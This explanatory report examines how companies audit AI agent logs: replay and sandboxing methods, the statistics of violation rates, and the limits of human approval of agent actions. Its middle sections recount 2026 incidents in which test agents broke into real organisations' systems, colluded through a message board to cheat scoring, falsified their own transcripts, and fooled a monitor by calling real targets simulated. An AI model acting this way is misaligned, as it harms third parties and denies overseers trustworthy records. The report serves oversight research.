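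A fresh run may also differ because the data or the model has changed. After the complaint, staff may have corrected the customer's record, so a fresh run that queries the live database could send a harmless email. Websites change without notice. The developer may have updated or withdrawn the model, so a fresh run would test a different model from the one that wrote the email. Reusing the random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of random draws) doesn't solve these problems. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording the seed but warns that it doesn't guarantee repetition, whether the model runs remotely or locally.

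### What deterministic inference costs

Engineers can remove the effect of batching by making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a deterministic mode in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. The mode also allows random sampling that gives the same results when the seed is the same. LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues found a larger slowdown when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. Total output fell by 56%, from 931 to 415 tokens a second, because all 11 had to use the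 slower method. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, recalculates them in a fixed arrangement and redoes any that differ. Only requests that need repeatability are checked, and the team lists auditing among the uses.

More recent systems have reduced the slowdown further. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) pads batches to a fixed size and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than the standard deterministic method. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast calculations and fixes only the choices that depend on the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. These are the developers' own measurements on two open-weight models, after tuning for each load. If they hold elsewhere, speed will no longer be a strong reason to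 avoid deterministic serving.

However, CoRun's guarantee covers only runs with the same model weights, hardware, software and configuration, so a change of chip can break it. The original run must also have used deterministic serving. If the company switches it on after the complaint, it will get the same email every time, but that may not be the email the customer received. A company that rents a model over the internet usually controls none of these conditions. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) could not get exact replay through the one hosted route they tried.

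Where deterministic inference is available, an auditor can check whether a stored model reply is genuine by running the model once and comparing the new reply with the stored one. Repeating the run with the same seed does not show how often the agent would break a rule, because every run would produce the same output. An investigator who wants to estimate that rate has to vary the seed.

### Why fresh runs need a sandbox

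Fresh runs also execute tool calls. If the company repeated the email run 50 times with its real mail tool, the customer could receive 50 more emails, some with the same disclosure. Repeating a payment would move the money again. Even a query can do harm, since each one sent to the courier might disclose the customer's phone number again.

Fresh runs therefore need a sandbox, an isolated environment whose tools act on copies. A simulated mail tool could save the email and return the usual confirmation without sending anything. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox when a developer runs a destructive tool live. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), which presents a method for finding the step that caused a failure, uses simulated tools and does not cover real tools with side effects.

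A sandbox needs more than stored tool results, because a fresh run may make requests that the original run did not. The original agent might have searched for a customer by name, while the fresh run searches by phone number, for which there is no stored result. *Replayable Financial Agents* calls for an explicit rule for such unmatched requests and for resetting any simulated data between attempts. A copy of the database from the day of the original run would work for both searches, but few companies are likely to keep one for every run.

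It is also easy to restore a run incorrectly without noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed script in place of a model to rule out the model as a source of differences. The restored copies of each state had the same contents and behaved identically to each other. Yet they diverged from the original run in nine states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time, because the saved state omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original.

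An investigator who compared only the copies would have concluded that the restoration worked. Checking only the final results would also have missed the fault, because the script retried failed calls and the results matched in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a real model does. They add that none of the earlier replay work they examined reports how often a restored run matches the original, which makes its findings harder to assess.

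In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used a stricter check. They repeated every recorded action up to the chosen point and confirmed that each result matched the original byte for byte. They could do this because their agents worked in a simulated online shop whose tools always gave the same result for the same data. It would be much harder to restore a company's real systems this exactly.

### Fifty fresh runs of the email case

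Suppose the company restores the email run to the point after both queries returned and before the agent wrote the email. It runs the agent from there 50 times in a sandbox, and a reviewer finds that 12 of the resulting emails disclose another customer's data. The estimated violation rate is 24%.

Another 50 runs would probably give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval, which Shah also uses, gives a plausible range for the true rate:

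$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is the observed share of violations (0.24), n is the number of runs (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 14% to 37%. With 200 runs and the same share of violations, it would narrow to about 19% to 30%, but the runs would cost four times as much.

The estimate is precise enough to establish that the disclosure was not a freak event, but it applies only to this saved point. It does not measure the base rate, the share of all the agent's runs that contain such a violation, because most customers' queries will not return the same data. If the true rate at the saved point were 2%, fifty runs would still have about a 36% chance of showing no violation, so failing to reproduce an incident is weak evidence that the log is wrong.

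### Why the 24% does not prove a cause

All 50 runs contained the same database result, courier reply and staff member's instruction. Any of these, or some combination, could have caused the 12 violations. The original email was also one random sample, and the violation rate does not explain why that sample went wrong.

To test a suspected cause, the company has to change it and keep everything else the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that researchers should require this kind of evidence before they blame a failure on something in an agent's history. If the company suspects a planted instruction in the courier's reply, it could replace the reply with harmless text of the same length and run the agent another 50 times from the same point. If two runs violated the rule, the estimated violation rate would be 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 13%.

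That would be good evidence that the courier's text makes disclosure more likely, but the violation in the original email might still have happened without it. On these numbers, and assuming the text never prevents a violation, about four in every 24 violations would have happened anyway. The company could reasonably treat the courier's text as the probable cause, with odds of roughly five to one.

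The choice of starting point can mislead too. If the company restarts the run before the database query, the model also gets another chance at every later decision. The query may then seem to matter even if the mistake always happens during drafting. To avoid this, Shah tests each step in turn and selects the last one where redoing the decision still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. Some failures need two mistakes, such as choosing the wrong customer record and then skipping a check of the address. For these, Shah averages each step's effect over many combinations of repeated and redrawn steps. In an artificial test in which two steps were equally responsible, the method gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45. It has not yet been shown to find the right step in real incidents.

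A change that prevents a failure may not correct what originally caused it. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent handling a claim for late-delivery compensation sent an inadequate email. Changes at two different steps helped. Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in five of five continuations, and looking up an order at step 34 instead led to success in three of five.

Some agents also recover without any help. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures that recurred when the same agent tried the task again. When they restarted these runs from a random step, keeping the agent's original action at that step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore subtract the success rate of these unchanged restarts from that of each proposed repair, because an investigator could otherwise easily credit a useless fix.

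### Does replay save reviewers' time?

The case is strongest for repeated checks of software. Chawla and Koul ran tests for all six incidents in 3.6 milliseconds, and a company could run such tests after every change to its code. It could then confirm that the safeguard still works without investigating those incidents again, though someone would still have to write each test and decide what counts as unsafe.

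Replay may also help a reviewer find the right part of a long run. Canale and Soulis gave 13 AI models the transcripts of the 62 failures, which averaged 66 steps, and asked each model for one replacement action. The highest-scoring model's suggestions raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the unchanged restart. A reviewer could start with the suggested step instead of reading the whole transcript. But there were five failures that no model repaired, and when the researchers asked one model twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. The simulated shop also had a program that checked every final result exactly, including refunds to the cent.

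The email case has no such program, so a reviewer has to compare each of the 50 emails with the customer database. At two minutes each, this would take 100 minutes. The harmless-text test would take another 100, not counting the work of building the sandbox. If reading the original transcript takes 20 minutes, replay makes the investigation about ten times as long. The extra time may be worthwhile if the same fault affects thousands of customers.

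Chawla and Koul measured computing time, and Canale and Soulis tested models as investigators, so neither study shows how long people take. A direct test would give some reviewers only the transcripts of known incidents and others a replay system as well, then compare their speed and accuracy. Neither team ran such a test, so a company deciding how many reviewers to hire has no measured time saving to use.

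## What happened when investigators searched large agent logs?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. To find out what had happened, investigators had to search far more agent records than anyone could read. Anthropic and a team of outside investigators have since published accounts that are probably the best evidence so far of what a large audit takes.

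### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether Claude had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on Thursday 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic started contacting the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

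All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

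That is six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Spot checks will usually miss cases this rare. A reviewer who picked 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Sampling works much better when violations are common. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test of Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. A reviewer reading ten runs at random would have had about a 93% chance of seeing at least one of the nine.

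Anthropic used AI agents to search the 141,006 runs rather than having people read them all. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, attributes this to the volume of material and the wish to disclose quickly. The runs are also very long. The one in which Mythos 5 published its package has 1,881 numbered actions, so a person spending 30 seconds on each would need almost 16 hours to read it.

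The quick search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The search appears to have missed this incident because of a mistake in choosing which runs to include.

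Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including some from other evaluations and from its training environments. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 153,000 hours, or a year's work for about 85 full-time staff.

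The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, though this does not rule out milder ones. Finding the four again is fairly weak evidence that the method works. If every incident were equally easy to find, a search that missed half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that missed 30% would do so 24% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it set up the search.

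### A second look changed the explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its recorded reasoning, and Anthropic accepted this as what Claude believed. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

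Part of the new evidence came from restarting runs with one thing changed. Anthropic restarted the Mythos 5 run at action 67, where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and edited the preceding result to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of continuations whose reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, no continuation published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to do it.

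Anthropic interprets this as a sign that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. A more charitable reading is that the model may have considered a simulation more likely even when it wrote that a server might be real. The fact that the explicit statement did stop it suggests this, but a second test counts against it. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the run, without the rest of the conversation, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1% of actions.

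In July, Anthropic cited the unreleased research model as grounds for cautious optimism because it had worked out that its target was real and stopped unprompted. But when Anthropic restarted the same run multiple times, the model continued the attack in most of them. The log had recorded the original stop accurately, but nobody could have told from the log alone that the stop was partly luck.

Anthropic acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. In the longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the tool results. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and staff could not check them all by hand. The company was also investigating its own product, although it has published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation.

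Anthropic has given METR access for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early November 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this assessment is separate from METR's probe into the hacking incidents.

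### Six days at OpenAI

METR has published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three people could establish in six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

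OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July some began leaving messages in a shared software store. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, mostly to look for ways to cheat the scoring program. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

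Wijk and colleagues had planned a single two-day visit to OpenAI. They first worked there from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. They returned on 5 and 6 August with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and again on 15 and 16 August for a more complete set of transcripts. Their report came out on 26 August.

The return visits made a large difference. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for traces of the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300 after removing duplicates. Until the third visit, the team had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared repeatedly in the messages, was a phase of some collective project. They then learned that it was part of the names of two agents, one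 of which turned out to be an important coordinator.

OpenAI also supplied 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most were fragments of files, and after reassembly they came to more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading each one for 30 seconds would take about 583 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days could read for a total of 144 hours, about a quarter of the time needed.

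Thirty seconds per item is also optimistic, because about 6,000 of the items were whole files, and Wijk and colleagues found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context. The transcripts were much longer, often many millions of tokens each. Even if they averaged only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work for one person.

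The team therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. That is around $300 per transcript, or $2,800 for each of the 144 person-hours. An auditor paying for this would probably spend far more on machine analysis than on salaries.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read them, nearly a quarter of the team's total time. Wijk and colleagues describe the reports as often hard to understand and poor at highlighting the most important findings. They spot-checked what they could but had to defer substantially to the agents. They missed some errors for a while and expect that others remain.

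Two of the investigators' concerns would apply to almost any audit that relies on an AI model to read the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. The same model also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no specific case of this but were not confident that they would have. Having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis might have reduced the second concern.

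Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both claims are believable, so the report's broad findings are more reliable than its anecdotes. It is hard to see how 700 agents could have joined an attack without leaving plenty of evidence, but an account of why one agent did something may rest on a summary that nobody checked.

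To test how complete their transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The board provided the independent count needed to calculate a coverage rate, but the test did not measure activity by agents that communicated only elsewhere. The team's scans suggested that other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

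The team could not run the main model again. It was an unreleased OpenAI model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI stated that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators could therefore report what the agents did and the reasons the agents gave, but could not check those reasons with new runs. At Anthropic, a check of that kind overturned the first explanation within six weeks.

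### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained passages an agent had falsified, so that the record of a tool call differed from what the agent had done. The evidence was clear in at least 96 transcripts. At least 20% of the agents expressed an interest in tampering with their records.

All the falsified passages the team found were small and easy to spot, and they appear to have been trials of the technique. The team looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but such a search will catch clumsy forgeries more often than good ones, so 7% is best treated as a minimum. Some agents also wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. The team saw no sign that any succeeded but could not rule it out.

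In every case the team saw, the agent was trying to deceive the automated scorer, which it expected to read the transcript and disqualify cheats. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. Expecting a review was enough to make the agents try to falsify the evidence. Agents in ordinary use may never have such a strong incentive, and most would lack the hacking skills. But a company that scores or rewards its agents based on their logs gives them a similar reason to alter the logs.

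A higher integrity level would only have preserved the false entries, and a separate ledger like the one in *Hearsay* would also have stored them, because the model had received them. A second record from the system that received the tool call could have exposed them, unless the agents had also taken control of that system.

The agents' own reasoning was the one thing they seemed uninterested in falsifying. In one transcript, a command returned a different word from the one it should have, and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the trial had worked. A log without the model's reasoning, such as the format Bindschaedler and colleagues designed, would have recorded the odd result without the explanation.

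### How long the violations went unnoticed

The delays below run from the violation to the moment when the company operating the agent found out.

| Case | Setting | Violation | Company found out | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Test | January 2026 | August or early September 2026 | At least 6 months |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July review | Test | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks |
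| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | Unclear | 18 June 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 11 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Test | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |
| Internal agent at Meta | Ordinary use | March 2026 | Same day | 2 hours |

The Medicare case concerns a portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Meta case is the exposure of user and company data that Srikumar and Nguyen mention. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in August 2026, gives the date on which OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in before that date, on 16 July, so it noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

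Delays calculated from known cases are probably too short, because the table can't include violations that nobody has found yet, and the ones that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing. The incident that now has the longest delay would have been missing from the table until August 2026.

The Anthropic and Hugging Face cases were tests in which the agents were told to hack something and ran without the safeguards that normally stop them, so how often they broke the rules is a poor guide to ordinary work. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The dates of the Medicare case do not show whether that agent was in training, in a test or working for a customer.

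The Meta agent is the only one in the table that was clearly in ordinary use, and its delay is by far the shortest, but one case is too few to conclude that companies notice violations faster in ordinary use. In some ways, tests should be easier to audit than ordinary use. Anthropic knew each run's task, held the transcripts itself and could search them all within a day or two of deciding to. The evidence about a customer-facing agent is often split among several parties, and the categories Anthropic lists for its search of 481 million transcripts do not include customers' runs.

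### Failures to record, look, recognise and report

Detection delays can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Missing records caused less trouble in these cases than might be expected. The transcripts from OpenAI gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to develop a way to estimate when each action occurred. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity. These gaps slowed the investigators and left them somewhat less certain, but they could still reconstruct the attack.

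Most of Anthropic's delay in finding the incidents came from not looking for them. It had evidence of the January incident in its files for at least six months, and the review that found the next three took about a day. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since added a classifier for this purpose. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, the classifier blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

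METR (2026) also searched its own evaluations and announced on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's initial scan also seemed complete until someone found the transcripts it had left out.

A developer can have a violation on record without recognising it. PyPI's security system removed Mythos 5's package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from the July review. PyPI had recognised the package as malicious but had no reason to connect it with a test at an AI company.

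Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, would have detected the three July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, and Anthropic concludes that it would probably have missed that incident. The model's reasoning kept describing the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

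Monitors sometimes need to see the reasoning. In the research model's run, the monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm it was causing; nothing in the tool calls or their results set it off. To catch both incidents, a reviewer would have to run the check twice, once with the reasoning and once without, which would take roughly twice as much computing.

The last kind of failure is knowing about a violation and not telling the people it affects. Anthropic notified the organisations three days after identifying its first three incidents, and published three days after that. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. For the people whose data were at risk, that delay matters as much as the weeks before anyone at OpenAI knew.

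Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, mentions that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in early September. Because the company already knew about the hijackings, more reviewers or better internal logs would not have shortened the time it withheld the information.

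## How well do people review what agents do?

In Anthropic's own cases, most of the delay in detection occurred because nobody was looking at the records. Reviewing more records helps only if reviewers notice the violations they contain, and the people who approve agents' actions often miss them.

### The test with 1,053 paid testers

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its actions. Partway through each session, a prompt for a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command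 did not run it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. An automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue probably explains some of the drop from 17% to 5%. But people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position of the dangerous command, or how many testers saw it late.

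Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results in an announcement that the automated monitor would become the default for most plans. It also tells customers that fewer interruptions mean more output. The article does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were. The testers' background is also slightly unclear, because the text calls them professional testers, while the chart caption, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls them developers.

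Anthropic's testers had little to lose, since they were not working on their own projects. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on 18 interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that 82.2% of those asked said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of Anthropic's testers may have reasoned that a destructive command would not hurt anyone in the test. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The low stakes probably mattered more, in which case 13.6% is too low an estimate for people working on their own systems, but Anthropic's study cannot show by how much.

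The figure also doesn't measure how well a trained auditor would do. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and each prompt interrupted it. An auditor reads a record to find violations, usually with a written rule to check against and no other task to finish. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if the review is slower and more deliberate than what most of the testers did.

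### What a 97% approval rate can show

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to the same article. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported 93% in March. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it still takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading.

The approval rate alone can't show how well people review. Suppose that two of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses only those two, approves 99.8% of prompts, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Somebody who refuses 30 prompts at random approves 97%, the figure Anthropic reports, and will miss both dangerous ones about 94% of the time. When nearly all actions are harmless, good and bad reviewers have nearly the same approval rate. The increase from 93%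 to 97% is just as ambiguous, since users may have become less attentive or Claude may have made fewer requests that they disliked.

To judge reviewers, a company needs to know how often they refuse dangerous actions and how often they refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's test measured the first rate, and the production data give a rough idea of the second. If the testers behaved like ordinary users, they refused dangerous commands four to five times as often as typical ones (13.6% compared with 3%), so they were paying some attention. After 50 prompts, they refused 5% of dangerous commands, which is not much better than refusing commands at random at the typical 3% rate.

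Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible, because a plan is a natural place to correct a misunderstanding. But people also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another approach or wanting one more feature. Many users probably do read plans and react to them, but they might still miss a dangerous step, and Anthropic reports no test in which it planted one.

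### Can people do better?

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher refusal rate. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people, who decided on each action separately, blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and only about 6% of the required ones. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

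That is more than four times the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, even though many of the actions were less obviously harmful. Several differences could explain the gap. The prompts used plain language and stated the data, recipient or amount involved. The participants had no other work, and the session was short. Overreach also made up more than a third of the actions, so participants soon had reason to expect it. A company could copy the plain language and give reviewers time free of other work, but violations will usually be far rarer in real deployments.

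Even in these favourable conditions, reviewers approved two in five overreaching actions. The rate varied greatly with the action. In the same group, 88.2% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 20.6% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Reviewers seem to have judged actions more by their usefulness or risk than by whether anyone had asked for them. That may be sensible for a private user, but the call that most of them approved would be a violation in a company that forbids agents to contact outside parties without being asked.

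Yan's results suggest that showing people fewer prompts, an obvious remedy for fatigue, will not by itself make them review carefully. For a second group, software approved eight routine actions and left participants to review the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all eighteen prompts. Participants in a third group wrote their own standing rules beforehand and saw 10.9 prompts on average. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions that reached them, though Yan cautions that their own rules determined which prompts they saw. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to set in, so the experiment does not refute Anthropic's finding about long sessions.

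### Attention, trust and overload

Research on other kinds of automation is consistent with Anthropic's test. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated, and that they monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Both conditions apply to a developer who approves commands while writing code. Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. In one experiment the paper cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

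Many developers admit that they don't read agents' permission requests carefully. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. These are self-reports, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

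Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review agents' actions much more closely. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to be just that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more. For six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did. The survey cannot establish what causes these patterns, and its respondents were not a representative sample, but it gives companies little reason to expect that circulating stories of past incidents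 will improve approvals.

Supervising agents is also tiring. In the same survey, 83% of respondents said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. The most common complaint was having to read code they had not written.

Security teams have had a similar problem with alerts for much longer. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They don't give the number of people surveyed or define burnout in their article. The figure is a reason to expect high turnover and tired reviewers, but it doesn't measure missed alerts, so it can't be used to estimate how many violations a team will overlook.

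### When output doubles and the reviewers don't

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks code review across a whole company for more than two years, whereas approval prompts test one person's attention over a few minutes or hours. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company, a mid-sized software firm, set a goal of doubling engineering output with AI within 12 months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

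The researchers obtained records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests written per month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase is due to AI. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplies an individual developer's output by about 1.5.

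The firm's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The median request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

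The percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 in early 2025, the firm had about 310 a year later. If the review shares apply to the same dates, the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that the lost human reviews had not been catching much, which is plausible for approvals without comment. Another is that these measures miss the harm. He and colleagues consider the results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they could not observe defects, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain. Reversals are an even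 weaker measure for an auditor, because if an agent's change quietly sends customer data to the wrong place, the program may still work perfectly and nobody will have a reason to reverse the change.

When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. These changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge. The comparison relies on the firm's own labels for AI-written work. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and had no limit on its AI budget, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

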